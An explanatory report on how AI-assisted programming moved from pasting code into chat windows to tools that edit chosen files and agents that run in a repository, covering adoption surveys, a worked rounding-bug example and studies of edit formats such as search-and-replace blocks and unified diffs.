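# From Chat Windows to Coding Agents: How AI-Assisted Programming Moved from Copy and Paste to Tools That Read, Edit and Run a Repository

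## What are the three ways of coding with a language model?

AI-assisted programming is the use of a language model to write, change or explain computer code. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text, including source code, to continue whatever text it receives. If a developer asks in English for a function that adds sales tax to a price, the model writes one. The models became far more capable between 2022 and 2026, and the way people work with them changed too. At first, developers copied and pasted code to and from a chat window. Later, they began using tools that write the model's changes into files the developer picks, and then agents that search a project, edit it and run its programs on their own. Developers still use all three.

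### The basic terms

Models read and write text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and vendors mostly bill by the token. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can process in one call, including its answer. The model itself keeps nothing between calls, so the text of each call must include all the information it needs about a project. A large project does not fit in the window, so a person or a program has to choose which parts to include.

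Developers keep a project in a repository, which contains its files and the history of changes to them. Each recorded change is a commit. A diff lists the lines that a change removes and adds. A test is a small program that runs part of the project and compares the result with the right answer, so it either passes or fails. On a team, a developer usually submits a change as a pull request, a proposal that colleagues review before anyone merges it into the shared version.

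A model only produces text, so it cannot open a file or start a program itself. A harness is the program around the model that builds the prompts (the text that goes into each call), carries out actions and enforces permissions. The model requests an action with a tool call, a short structured message such as "read this file" or "run the tests". The harness performs the action and puts the result into the next prompt.

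### Four questions that separate them

Every way of coding with a model determines who selects the code the model sees, who applies the edits, who runs the code, and when a person reviews the work.

In chat assistance, the model has no direct access to the project, so the developer chooses the relevant code, pastes it into the conversation with a question, reads the reply, copies the useful part back into the right place and runs the program to see whether it works.

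With a chosen-file tool, the developer still names the files, but the tool sends their contents to the model and writes the model's changes into them. The model gives these changes in an edit format, a text convention that lets a program apply them. The developer then looks at a diff and usually runs the tests.

The developer gives a coding agent a task instead of a selection of files. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents on the code-hosting site GitHub, defines a coding agent as "a LLM [large language model] running in a loop with tool access" that works toward a goal. If asked to build a feature and make the tests pass, the agent might search for the relevant code, edit until the program compiles, and then keep making corrections until the tests pass. The developer can still point it to particular files, which saves it some searching.

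| Way of working | Who selects the code the model sees | Who applies the edit | Who runs the code | When a person looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistance | The developer, by pasting | The developer, by copying back | The developer | Before any code enters the project |
| Chosen-file tool | The developer, by naming files | The tool | Usually the developer | At each edit, in a diff |
| Coding agent | Mostly the model, through tool calls | The harness, at the model's request | The harness, at the model's request | Anywhere from every action to the finished pull request |
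| Side branch: autocomplete | The editor, from the code around the cursor | The editor, once the developer accepts | The developer | At each suggestion |

Autocomplete became a mass product before the other three and is separate from them. As the developer types, the editor suggests the next line or block in grey, and the developer can accept it with a keystroke, without stating a task. It makes a person who is already writing code faster, so the rest of this report mentions it only in passing.

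The last column depends on settings as much as on the product, because the same agent can run with or without manual approval. Robbes and colleagues describe a range from developers who approve each action by hand to those who let the harness accept every tool call.

Researchers often divide these tools into only two groups. *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) groups autocomplete and chat together as "copilots", which help a developer who stays in command, and contrasts them with agents. In its comparison of ten products from spring 2025, all five copilots had autocomplete but could not act autonomously, and the reverse was true of the five agents. The two-way split is good for experiments, but it hides the step at which developers stopped copying and pasting text by hand, which removed a lot of clerical work, but still decided which files were relevant.

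### How the tools arrived

- June 2021: GitHub, which Microsoft owns, opened a preview of Copilot, an autocomplete tool inside the code editor.
- November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT. Coding by copy and paste became common practice without anyone having designed a product for it.
- 2023: Two tools put the model's edits straight into a developer's files. Cursor is a code editor built around a model; aider is an open-source program for the terminal, the text window in which developers type commands.
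- 2024: The start-up Cognition presented Devin, which it marketed as an AI software engineer, and academic researchers released SWE-agent, an open agent for repairing faults in real repositories.
- February 2025: Anthropic released Claude Code, an agent that works in the terminal.
- April 2025: OpenAI followed with Codex CLI, also for the terminal (CLI stands for command-line interface).
- February 2026: GitHub made Copilot CLI, its own terminal agent, generally available.
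- August 2026: SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, as Cursor confirmed in an announcement. On November 30 the product took the name Grok Build, which Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, reported the same day.

Copilot CLI reached general release less than four years after ChatGPT came out. Much of the research on these tools took a year or more to be published, so a good deal of it describes products that have since changed substantially.

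Cursor is the clearest case of a product moving between categories. Chen and colleagues listed it among the copilots in spring 2025, and Robbes and colleagues, writing less than a year later, name it as an agent. Both labels were reasonable because the product had changed in between. In its announcement, Cursor describes a path from completing the next few lines of code to building "AI teammates". The renaming brought the categories closer still. According to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026), one brand now covers both Cursor's editor and SpaceX's terminal tool, and both run on Cursor's agent harness. GitHub Copilot has similarly grown from autocomplete into a family that includes chat and agents. The three ways of working are therefore best understood as things a developer does, and one product may offer all of them.

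### How far agents have spread

Most developers were using AI of some kind before agents became common. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys developers every year. The share who used AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to its *A look back before we look forward* (2026).

Agents then spread quickly. In the 2025 survey, 14% of respondents used AI agents at work every day. When Stack Overflow (2026) asked again in April 2026, the figure was 37%, and 40% among developers. The full 2026 survey drew more than 30,000 people. Among those who use AI, 66% use coding agents and 63% use chatbots, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). Agents have therefore narrowly overtaken chatbots, though most respondents who use AI still use chatbots too. If both shares refer to the same group,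 at least 29% of it must use both.

Those people use AI fairly conservatively. About 67% use it to generate code in areas they already know and 61% to debug, but only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. In the same survey, Stack Overflow (2026) found that 48% trust the output when they can easily verify it, and fewer than 7% trust it for many tasks, including important decisions.

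A second large survey found much higher numbers. JetBrains, which makes code editors and sells its own coding agent, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026. Its report, *AI Coding Agents* (2026), reports that 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% daily.

A few months of growth may explain some of the gap between 68% and 40%, but probably not most of it. Stack Overflow asked in April about AI agents for any kind of work, while JetBrains asked professionals about coding agents and counted them "in one form or another", on the developer's machine or in the cloud. Our World in Data also cautions that Stack Overflow's respondents are not a random sample, because frequent visitors to the site are more likely to see the survey. JetBrains set quotas by region and reweighted its answers, partly to correct for people who know its products well.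 Its figure is the better guide to professional programmers, though using an agent weekly is a low bar. In January 2026, JetBrains (2026) found that 90% of developers regularly used at least one AI tool at work. By the summer the same share was using agents, which suggests that agents reached many people inside tools they already had.

Robbes and colleagues measured adoption by the traces that agents leave in public repositories, not by self-reports. They looked for instruction files with names such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, and for commits that credit an agent as author or co-author. In a sample of 128,018 GitHub projects, as of February 21, 2026, about 12% contained instruction files. Including commits raised the estimate of adoption to 22.20%, with a high estimate of 28.66%. Adoption had grown rapidly since March 2025, the month after Claude Code appeared. Younger projects were more likely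 to have adopted agents, but large and mature projects had adopted them at similar rates to small ones, which the researchers had not expected.

These percentages count projects, so they aren't directly comparable with the survey figures. They may also be too low, because developers can turn off an agent's traces with a setting, and work without those traces looks the same as a human's. A project can also count as an adopter with very little agent work.

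To know which way of working people actually follow, it helps to ask about the code instead of the product. JetBrains did this in the same survey. Developers estimated how much of the previous month's work code agents had written entirely, how much they had written themselves with AI help, and how much they had written alone. According to JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), the averages were about 47%, 38% and 27%. (They add up to more than 100% because respondents chose ranges and JetBrains averaged the midpoints.) Behind the averages JetBrains found clusters of people:

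- About 31% are "agentic coders", for whom agents write 84% of the code on average.
- About 47% mix agent-written code with code they write with AI help, and write some by hand.
- About 23% still write most of their code manually.

The differences by place and language are large. In China, Japan and South Korea, 32% to 35% of developers have agents write more than 80% of their code, against about 16% in Europe and the UK. Developers who work mainly in Go, JavaScript or TypeScript report that agents write a little over half of their code, while C and C++ programmers still write 38% of theirs by hand. Senior developers have agents write a larger share of their code than juniors do. These are self-reports about a month's work, and few people keep count, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Reporting errors are less likely to explain the large differences between groups. Nearly every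 professional developer now has access to an agent, but most still write a good part of their code in other ways.

### An example: the missing cent

A small invented example helps compare the three ways of working. A web shop keeps its code in a repository of 200 files, and customers have noticed that some order totals are a cent off. One test, the checkout test, fails. It orders a mug at $4.25 with a 10% discount and expects a total of $3.83, but the program calculates $3.82. The exact price is $3.825, and the shop rounds half a cent up.

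The failure shows up in `checkout.py`, but the mistake is three imports away, in `money.py`. `checkout.py` imports code from `cart.py`, which imports from `pricing.py`, which imports from `money.py`. A function there called `round_cents` rounds half a cent to the nearest even cent, so $3.825 becomes $3.82 instead of $3.83. This is an accepted convention and the default in some programming tools. Only some totals are wrong because rounding half a cent up sometimes gives the same result. For example, a $4.35 mug comes to $3.915 after the discount, which becomes $3.92 under either rule.

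The correct fix changes one line in `money.py`. Invoices and refunds also call `round_cents`, so adding the missing cent in `checkout.py` would make the test pass but leave invoices and refunds wrong. A developer who pastes only `checkout.py` into a chat window leaves out the code that contains the mistake.

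## How did coding by copy and paste work, and where did it fail?

In chat assistance, everything that passes between the model and the project goes through the developer's clipboard. One round of work looks like this:

1. The developer picks the code that seems relevant and pastes it into the conversation.
2. They describe the problem: what the program should do, what it does instead, and ideally which versions of which libraries it uses.
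3. They read the reply, which usually mixes explanation with blocks of code.
4. They copy the useful code and fit it into the right place in the right file.
5. They run the program or its tests.
6. If something goes wrong, they paste the error into the same conversation and return to step 3.

### The missing cent, by clipboard

In the web shop, the developer sees the checkout test fail and opens `checkout.py`, which is short:

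```python
from cart import order_total

def checkout(order):
    return order_total(order)
```

They paste it with the complaint that the total should be $3.83 but is $3.82. A competent model will suspect rounding, and may suggest rounding half a cent up in `checkout.py`. That can't work, because `round_cents` has already turned $3.825 into $3.82 by the time the total gets there. Adding a cent there instead would overcharge the customer with the $4.35 mug, whose total of $3.92 was already correct.

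A more capable model could not find the cause from this prompt either. Its reply depends on the prompt and its training, and the shop's private `money.py` is in neither. Suppose a second shop has the same `checkout.py`, but its `pricing.py` cuts off fractions of a cent. The total there is also $3.82, so its developer pastes the same text. The two shops need different repairs in different files, but the prompt doesn't show which repair is needed. The best reply would suggest a possible cause and request the code that calculates the total.

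The developer then pastes `cart.py`, `pricing.py` and finally `money.py`, which contains the faulty line:

```python
def round_cents(amount):
    return amount.quantize(Decimal("0.01"), rounding=ROUND_HALF_EVEN)
```

Changing `ROUND_HALF_EVEN` to `ROUND_HALF_UP` fixes the bug, but finding that fix can take up to four exchanges. A developer who followed the imports first could have found it in one by pasting only `money.py`. Copy and paste works well for someone who already knows where the problem is, but locating the problem is often most of the work in debugging.

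### Code left out of the prompt

Much of the early research on coding by copy and paste uses conversations that developers chose to publish. In late May 2023 OpenAI began letting ChatGPT users share a conversation through a link. *DevGPT* (Xiao, Treude and colleagues, 2023) collected such links from GitHub and the technology forum Hacker News nine times between July and October of that year. The October 12 snapshot has 4,733 links (3,794 after removing repeats), with 29,778 prompts and their answers and 19,106 pieces of code. People probably share the conversations they found useful more often than the ones they gave up on, so the collection is a poor guide to how often chat failed, though it is more useful for studying how it failed.

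In *Towards Detecting Prompt Knowledge Gaps for Improved LLM-guided Issue Resolution*, Ehsani, Pathak and Chatterjee (2025) analysed 433 of these conversations from GitHub issues, which are reports of faults or requests for changes. They labelled prompts as having a knowledge gap if they lacked necessary information, mixed several problems together or gave unclear instructions. In open issues, 44.6% of prompts had such a gap, compared with 12.6% in closed issues. The most common problem was missing context, such as error logs, relevant project code or a description of what the developer had already tried.

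The researchers counted a conversation as successful if its issue was closed, which is a rough measure. Maintainers close issues for many reasons, and hard problems are more likely to stay open and are also harder to describe fully. The gap between 44.6% and 12.6% therefore overstates what better prompts alone would have achieved, though its direction fits the example of the missing cent.

Early context windows were small, which made the omissions worse. In June 2023, GPT-4's window held about 8,000 tokens. If the shop's 200 files average 100 lines each, at ten tokens a line, the repository comes to 200,000 tokens, or 25 times the window. Eight files would have filled it, leaving no room for a question or an answer. Long conversations hit the same limit because the chat product resends the earlier messages to the model with each new one. Once the oldest messages no longer fitted, the model's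 answers could contradict code that the developer had pasted an hour earlier.

Many current models have context windows of hundreds of thousands of tokens or more, so all 200 of the shop's files might now fit, but someone would still have to paste them in.

### Invented functions and wrong versions

A model writes a function name the way it writes everything else, by producing a likely continuation of the text. Because libraries follow naming conventions, a made-up name that fits those conventions can look as likely as a real one. A plain chat window doesn't look up the name or run the code, so the first real check comes when the developer does one or the other.

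*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023) tested the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, on 517 questions from Stack Overflow. The study compared each answer with the accepted human answer and with other sources such as official documentation, and found that 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained incorrect information. Of the errors in the code itself, 48% were wrong logic, 39% were misused or invented library functions, and only 2% were syntax errors, which a computer rejects at once.

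ChatGPT made errors in 58% of its answers to obscure questions, compared with 45% for popular ones. The error rate was also 58% for questions posted after its release, compared with 47% for older ones. Both differences are consistent with the model having been trained on less text about those subjects and so having to guess more. Kabir and colleagues also found that many debugging answers changed the wrong part of the pasted code, so pasting the right file was not always enough.

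The 52% figure is often quoted and easy to misread. An answer counted as incorrect if it contained a single wrong statement. Each question also got only one prompt in a fresh conversation, whereas a working developer would have run the code, seen some of the errors and pasted them back. The figure is a good reason not to trust a first answer from the free ChatGPT of 2023 without checking it, but it is weak evidence of how often today's models are wrong.

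Library versions cause a related problem. Libraries rename and remove functions, and a model trained on years of code has learned the old forms along with the new. Unless the developer says which version the project uses, the model has to guess. In *The role of library versions in Developer-ChatGPT conversations*, Raj and Costa (2024) found 486 DevGPT conversations with code that used outside libraries. Only 47 mentioned a version number, and in 39 of those the user had brought it up, sometimes by pasting in the project's list of dependencies. Ten conversations dealt with incompatible versions, and in nine of them ChatGPT's earlier answers had created the conflict. Ten conversations are too few to give a rate, but they show that coding by copy and paste could create new problems for the developer to fix.

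### Getting the answer back into the file

Even a correct answer still had to go into the file. Early models often returned only part of the code, with a comment such as "rest of code here" in place of the remainder. In *Why getting GPT-4 to modify files is hard*, Lu (2023) described this from experience with Sweep, a tool that used GPT-4 to change repositories automatically. When Sweep requested a whole file, files longer than about 50 lines eventually came back with such a placeholder. In Lu's example, GPT-4 is asked to add log messages to a small web server, and its reply includes the new messages but replaces the working code in most of the functions with a comment.

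Models probably picked up the habit from tutorials and forum answers, whose authors leave out unchanged code. A human reader knows what the comment stands for, but a developer who pastes the reply over the whole file deletes the code it replaced, and may not notice if no test covers that code. GPT-4 also made copying mistakes, such as dropping comments or changing the indentation, which in Python can alter what a program does. Lu thought that a person using ChatGPT could easily fix such mistakes, while a program could not. The developer of aider later measured how often models left placeholders.

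People also made mistakes when merging code. They could easily copy a function and miss the import line it needed, or paste in a new version and leave the old one further down. Python accepts two functions with the same name and uses the last one without warning, so the developer may test the fix and see no change.

Pasting the error back helped with some of this. Zhong, Zou and Adams (2025), in *Developer-LLM Conversations*, studied 587,568 chatbot conversations containing code, logged from April 2023 to July 2025. In a sample where a syntax error disappeared from one reply to the next, the developer had most often pointed out the error and asked for a fix. But some other faults became more common. Among Python tasks that went on for at least five exchanges, the share of replies with an undefined variable rose from 23.5% to 32.8%. Missing documentation in Java code fell from 78.1% to 63.4%.

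The Python figure may overstate the problem. The researchers checked the code in each reply with an automatic tool, which can fail a reply that gives only the changed function because the rest of the code is in the developer's own file. Tasks that take five exchanges are also likely to be harder than average. Still, longer conversations did not reliably produce cleaner code. The missing cent is also awkward to fix by copy and paste, because the program never crashes and the developer has no error message to paste, only a total that is slightly wrong.

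### What the method does well

Copy and paste has advantages, and several come from the same manual steps that make it slow. If the model suggests a command that deletes a folder, nothing is deleted until someone copies the command and runs it. Only the code that the developer pastes leaves the machine, which matters to a company that guards its source code, though people sometimes paste a password along with a configuration file. A question takes one call to the model, usually with a short prompt, so it costs little. Copy and paste also needs no installation and works with any language or editor.

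A person also sees every line before it enters the project, but how much protection that gives depends on the person. Kabir and colleagues asked 12 programmers, 11 of them students, to judge ChatGPT's answers alongside human ones. The participants could search the web and run the code, yet they overlooked the wrong information 39% of the time. They preferred ChatGPT's answer in 35% of cases, and those who preferred an incorrect one said it was thorough and well written. These results come from a small group that had only 20 minutes.

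Most of the failures above rarely arise with a short, self-contained piece of code or a question about how something works, because there is little context to leave out and little code to merge. Zhong and colleagues found that 81% of the conversations they collected consisted of a single prompt and reply. Some of those users must have given up after a bad answer, but many probably just had a quick question.

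### How chat products took over parts of the cycle

Vendors then removed some of the manual steps. In July 2023 OpenAI gave paying ChatGPT users Code Interpreter, which ran the model's Python code on OpenAI's servers and returned the output to the model. The model could now use error messages to revise its code, so a test run could reveal an invented function before the developer copied it. However, the code ran on a separate computer that had only the files the user had uploaded. If the user uploaded only `checkout.py` and its test, the shop's program would not start there, because `cart.py` would be missing.

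Side-by-side editing came next. Anthropic introduced Artifacts in June 2024, and OpenAI introduced canvas that October. Both show the code in a panel next to the conversation, where the model can revise it, so the developer no longer has to piece together the current version from a string of replies. The developer still has to copy the finished code back into the project.

Repository connections reduced the need to paste code into the chat. Anthropic offered business customers a link between Claude and GitHub in September 2024, and OpenAI added one to ChatGPT's research feature in May 2025. The product can then fetch code itself, so the model may reach `money.py` without anyone pasting it. Of the three changes, this one matters most for a bug like the missing cent. If the product can also write to the repository and run its tests, it is a coding agent with a chat window.

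### What developers still use chat for

Many developers still use chat to write code, although it has lost ground. In January 2026, 28% of professional developers used the ChatGPT chatbot for coding and related tasks at work, 8% used Gemini and 7% used Claude's chatbot, according to JetBrains' *Which AI Coding Tools Do Developers Actually Use at Work?* (2026). ChatGPT's chatbot was about as widely used as GitHub Copilot (29%) and much more widely used than Claude Code (18%).

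Usage records from one vendor show coding moving away from chat. In its March report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) put computing and mathematical tasks at 35% of conversations on its chat site, still the largest use. Their share there had fallen by 18% since August 2025, while their share of the traffic that programs, including Claude Code, send directly to the model had risen by 14%. Part of the fall may reflect new users who came with other questions. Anthropic attributes some of it to coding work moving to Claude Code, which seems right given how fast agents spread in the same months.

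The work still done in chat leans towards explanation. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations by what they produced, counting its chat product together with Cowork, its agent for office work. Explanations were the most common result, at 17%, and code and other technical work made up about a sixth. These figures cover all users, not just programmers. But explanations were more common in chat and Cowork than in Claude Code, and people who wanted a script or piece of code left fewer decisions to the model, by about half a point on a five-point scale.

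When Stack Overflow asked developers in 2026 where they look for answers, 70% said they ask an AI and 83% said they search online. Sixteen percent reported visiting Stack Overflow more often to check where an AI's answer came from.

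## How do tools edit the files a developer selects?

A developer who copies and pastes has to get the right code into the prompt and then get the answer back into the files. Tools that edit selected files do nearly all of the second job and help with the first. Aider, which Paul Gauthier develops, has worked this way in the terminal since 2023. In 2024 Cursor added an editing pane called Composer, and GitHub followed with Copilot Edits, a similar pane for the code editor VS Code. Both panes later gained agent modes. Cursor has since reused the name Composer, and Sacra's *Cursor builds Composer for fast coding* describes it as a model that Cursor offers for agent work.

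A round of work with any of the three goes roughly like this:

1. The developer adds one or more files and describes the change they want.
2. The tool builds a prompt from the request, the current text of those files, some information about the rest of the project, and instructions on how to write edits.
3. The model replies with edits in that format.
4. The tool finds the place for each edit and writes it into the file.
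5. The developer reads a diff, runs the tests, and keeps or undoes the change.

The tool reads the files again for each request, so the model works from the current code, not from a copy pasted earlier.

### Adding and dropping files

In aider, the developer types `/add money.py` to add a file and `/drop money.py` to remove it. In Composer and Copilot Edits, the developer picks files from a list. Adding a file in aider puts its full text into the prompt and lets the model edit it, so the developer has a good idea in advance of which files may change.

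*9 posts tagged “aider”* shows a July 2024 session in a repository of 156 files. Willison added one file, `blog/search.py`, and asked what one of its search options did. Aider sent the model 3,884 tokens, including an outline of the repository with a budget of 1,024 tokens, and the answer cost two cents.

Dropping files matters too. In a January 2025 comment that Willison quotes, Gauthier wrote that every model seemed to get confused once a prompt grew past about 25,000 to 30,000 tokens. The models stopped following aider's instructions and copied code from the prompt incorrectly. Gauthier thought this might be the biggest problem aider's users had. This was one developer's experience with the models of the time, and the threshold is probably higher now. But it shows why selecting files was still useful with a large context window, since adding all 200 of the web shop's files would have exceeded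 that threshold several times over.

### The repository map

The chosen files usually depend on code elsewhere. Aider's *Building a better repository map with tree sitter* (2023) gives the example of replacing a class's print statements with calls to the project's own logging system. The model has to edit the class but only needs to know how to call the logging system, so sending the logging system's files in full would waste space in the prompt.

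Aider therefore adds a repository map, an outline that lists files with the lines that define their most important functions and classes. For the web shop, part of it might look like this:

```
cart.py:
    def order_total(order):
money.py:
    def round_cents(amount):
pricing.py:
    def discounted_price(item, discount):
```

To build the map, aider runs every source file through tree-sitter, a program that breaks code into its grammatical parts, to find where the project defines and uses each name. It then treats the files as points in a network, links each file to those it depends on, and ranks them. Repo-mapper, a separate library that makes the same kind of map, uses PageRank, according to its documentation. This is the method Google first used to rank web pages, here weighted towards the files the developer is working on. The highest-ranked files are those a reader would visit most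 often by starting at one of the developer's files, following references at random, and occasionally jumping back to the start.

Finally, aider adds entries from the top of the ranking until it reaches a token budget, which was 1,000 tokens by default in 2023. That averages five tokens per file for the web shop's 200 files, so aider has to leave out most of the project. It is likely to include `round_cents`, because prices, invoices and refunds all depend on it. A function that only one file calls might be left out, even if it contains the bug.

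The map also leaves out function bodies, so it can show the model that `round_cents` exists but not how it rounds. If the model needs more detail, it can request `money.py` by name and aider will add the file.

### Searching an embedding index

Some editors, including Cursor, also search the project by meaning. They rely on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a piece of text, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The search works in four steps:

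1. The tool splits the code into pieces, often one function each.
2. It computes an embedding for each piece and stores them all in an index.
3. When the developer makes a request, it computes an embedding for the request too.
4. It finds the pieces whose embeddings are closest and puts their code into the prompt.

A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity. The tool multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products and divides by the product of their vector lengths. The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the request "totals are a cent off" has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), `round_cents` has (0.6, 0.8) and a function that sends emails has (−0.6, 0.8). All three have length 1, so the division changes nothing. The request scores 0.48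 + 0.48 = 0.96 against `round_cents` and −0.48 + 0.48 = 0 against the email function, so the tool would pick `round_cents`.

The tool must recompute embeddings as files change to keep the index up to date. Some tools then use another model to sort the search results by relevance. Morph, a start-up that supplies parts for coding tools, sells models for both steps.

An embedding search can find code whose names have nothing in common with the request, which a plain text search can't. But it can also return code that is related to the problem without causing it. For example, a complaint about checkout totals also matches `checkout` and `order_total`, though neither causes the error. The repository map follows the actual references between files but doesn't take the request's meaning into account. Coding agents mostly search by running commands instead.

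### One change in three formats

Once the model knows what to change, it has to express the change in a form that a program can apply. Suppose the web shop's `money.py` has only seven lines. In the simplest format, the model writes out the whole file again:

```
money.py
from decimal import *

def round_cents(amount):
    return amount.quantize(Decimal("0.01"), rounding=ROUND_HALF_UP)

def format_price(amount):
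    return f"${amount:.2f}"
```

In a search-and-replace block, it copies the old code and then gives the new code. The tool looks for the first part in the file and puts the second part in its place:

```
money.py
<<<<<<< SEARCH
    return amount.quantize(Decimal("0.01"), rounding=ROUND_HALF_EVEN)
=======
    return amount.quantize(Decimal("0.01"), rounding=ROUND_HALF_UP)
>>>>>>> REPLACE
```

A unified diff is the format that developers know from version control. A minus sign marks a line to remove, a plus sign marks a line to add, and the other lines are unchanged context that helps to locate the edit:

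```diff
--- a/money.py
+++ b/money.py
@@ -1,7 +1,7 @@
 from decimal import *
 
 def round_cents(amount):
-    return amount.quantize(Decimal("0.01"), rounding=ROUND_HALF_EVEN)
+    return amount.quantize(Decimal("0.01"), rounding=ROUND_HALF_UP)
 
 def format_price(amount):
     return f"${amount:.2f}"
```

The numbers between the @ signs mean that the section starts at line 1 and is seven lines long, both before and after the change. A model has to write those numbers before it writes the section they describe.

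For a file this short, the diff is longer than the file. If `money.py` had 100 lines of about ten tokens each, rewriting it would take about 1,000 tokens, while the search-and-replace block would stay the same size. A model writes its answer one token at a time, so a longer answer takes more time and costs more.

*Copy-as-Decode* (Liu, 2026) compared the formats on 97 edits. A program, not a model, wrote the correct edit in each format, so the test measures the length of a correct answer. Whole files took 273.5 tokens on average, unified diffs 68.4 and search-and-replace blocks 47.8. Long prose documents account for most of the gap between whole files and the other two formats. On short Python fixes, a unified diff was no shorter than a whole-file rewrite (54.9 tokens against 53.8).

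| Format | Average output in Liu's test | How it usually goes wrong | Does the tool notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole file | 273.5 tokens | The model drops or alters code that it should have copied | No |
| Search-and-replace | 47.8 tokens | The search text matches nothing, or matches in several places | Yes, if the tool insists on exactly one match |
| Unified diff | 68.4 tokens | The context doesn't match the file, or the line numbers are wrong | Yes, if the tool checks the context |

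The last column is the most important because the model can try again if the tool reports that it found no match, but nobody gets an error message if the tool writes the edit in the wrong place. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) measured how often each failure happens when a file changes after the model reads it but before the edit arrives. The file can change because the developer kept typing or because an earlier edit in the same reply added a line.

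Althoubi took 640 edits to 224 Python files, determined the correct result of each in advance, and then shifted lines or changed the indentation in the files. Edits that gave only line numbers corrupted 99.1% of the files when lines had shifted by just one. Search-and-replace with exact matching never wrote to the wrong place, but it applied only 17.6% of the edits to the changed files and rejected the rest. A looser version that accepted near matches applied 97.7% correctly and put the other 2.3% in the wrong place. When an edit had several parts, the looser version went wrong 39% of the time.

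Search-and-replace did worse in Liu's test, where 11 of the 97 blocks produced the wrong result. In all 11, the search text appeared more than once, and Liu's program replaced the first match. Althoubi's program rejected such edits. The format's safety therefore depends on whether the tool rejects ambiguous edits, and each rejection requires another call to the model.

### Aider's tests from 2023

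The results of aider's early tests explain a lot about how later tools work, although the models tested are now obsolete. Aider's *GPT code editing benchmarks* used 133 Python exercises from the teaching site Exercism. For each exercise, aider sent the model the instructions and a file of unfinished functions, saved the model's edits and ran the tests. If any tests failed, the model got one more try with the first 50 lines of the error output. A model could fail an exercise by writing bad code or by returning good code in a format that aider couldn't read.

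Gauthier expected function calls to win. A function call was the forerunner of today's tool call: the model put its edit into JSON, a strict data format that programs can read easily. In fact, every model did worse with whole files sent as function calls than with whole files in plain text. Code is awkward to write in JSON, because each quotation mark needs a backslash and each line break needs a code. The new line in `money.py` would look like this:

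```
"    return amount.quantize(Decimal(\"0.01\"), rounding=ROUND_HALF_UP)\n"
```

GPT-3.5 often ignored the required structure altogether and called a function named "python" that didn't exist.

The penalty was smaller for some later models. In August 2024 Gauthier again compared code in plain text with code in JSON, averaging five runs. Willison reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 60.5% in plain text to 54.1% in JSON, but the May version of GPT-4o fell only from 60.0% to 59.6%. Agents now routinely send edits as tool calls, probably because vendors have since trained their models to do it well.

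In the 2023 test, GPT-4 did about as well with search-and-replace blocks as with whole files, and the blocks were much faster and cheaper, so aider used them for GPT-4. Aider kept the whole-file format for GPT-3.5, which sometimes copied the entire old file into the search half of a block and the entire new file into the replace half. This was worse than rewriting the file. According to Aider's *Editing format*, whole files are also the default for lesser-known models, because they are the easiest format to get right.

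The next test looked for the placeholder comments that models leave in place of code. Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* used 89 refactoring tasks (changes to the structure of code that should not alter its behaviour) from nine open-source Python projects. Each task required the model to move a function, unchanged, out of a large class. An automatic check tested whether the file was still valid Python, whether the moved function was about its original size, and whether the class had shrunk to match.

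GPT-4 Turbo passed 20% of the tasks with search-and-replace blocks and left placeholders in 12 tasks. With unified diffs, it passed 61% and left placeholders in four. The older GPT-4 improved from 26% to 59%, although 28% of the files were too big for its context window. Gauthier also tried prompting tricks that were popular at the time, such as telling the model that the user had no hands and would tip $2,000, but they lowered the scores.

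Gauthier's explanation is that diffs usually go to a program, so the model writes more carefully than it would for a human reader. That may be true, but the rise from 20% to 61% is about 36 extra tasks, and only eight fewer tasks had placeholders. Most of the gain must have come from something else, probably edits that aider could apply correctly.

Aider used an unusual version of the format, telling the model to leave out line numbers and then treating each section of the diff as a search-and-replace operation. It asked for the old and new versions of whole functions instead of scattered single lines. Without that request, editing errors rose by 30% to 50%. If a section didn't match, Aider tried again with different indentation, looked for new lines that lacked a plus sign, or split the section into smaller ones. When Gauthier turned off this flexible patching, editing errors rose ninefold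 on the Exercism exercises. Flexible patching was a sensible choice for models that copied badly, though Althoubi's results show the risk of making it too flexible.

Lu's tool Sweep adopted search-and-replace after other formats had failed. Whole-file rewrites were unreliable, so Lu had GPT-4 give line numbers instead. It got them wrong even when the prompt numbered every line, which left lines missing or duplicated. Search-and-replace worked far better, but GPT-4 sometimes miscopied the search text, for example writing `start_task` where the file had `create_task`, and then used the wrong name in the new code. Sweep eventually used two steps, in which GPT-4 roughly identified the passage and Sweep then found the actual text and returned it to GPT-4 for editing.

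### Newer tests of edit formats

Later research also found that line numbers are a poor way to locate an edit, but it did not find that unified diffs are the best format. In *Diff-XYZ*, Glukhov, Bogomolov and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 real changes from open-source projects in five programming languages. They gave each model the old and new code and asked it to write the edit that turns the old code into the new. An answer counted as correct if applying it produced the new code exactly, apart from blank lines.

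| Model | Search-and-replace | Unified diff |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 95% | 81% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 94% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 73% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion parameters | 68% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion parameters | 28% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 7% | 50% |

Glukhov and colleagues suggest that search-and-replace is easier because each block is independent of the others and the model doesn't have to predict line numbers. GPT-4.1 nano, a very small model, is a notable exception.

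This result conflicts with aider's less than it seems to. Glukhov and colleagues gave the models the finished code, so they measured only how well the models write the notation. Aider measured a whole task, using a patcher that tolerated imperfect edits and a model with a particular bad habit. The newer study also covers only models that answer in a single pass without reasoning first, and the strongest models no longer work that way.

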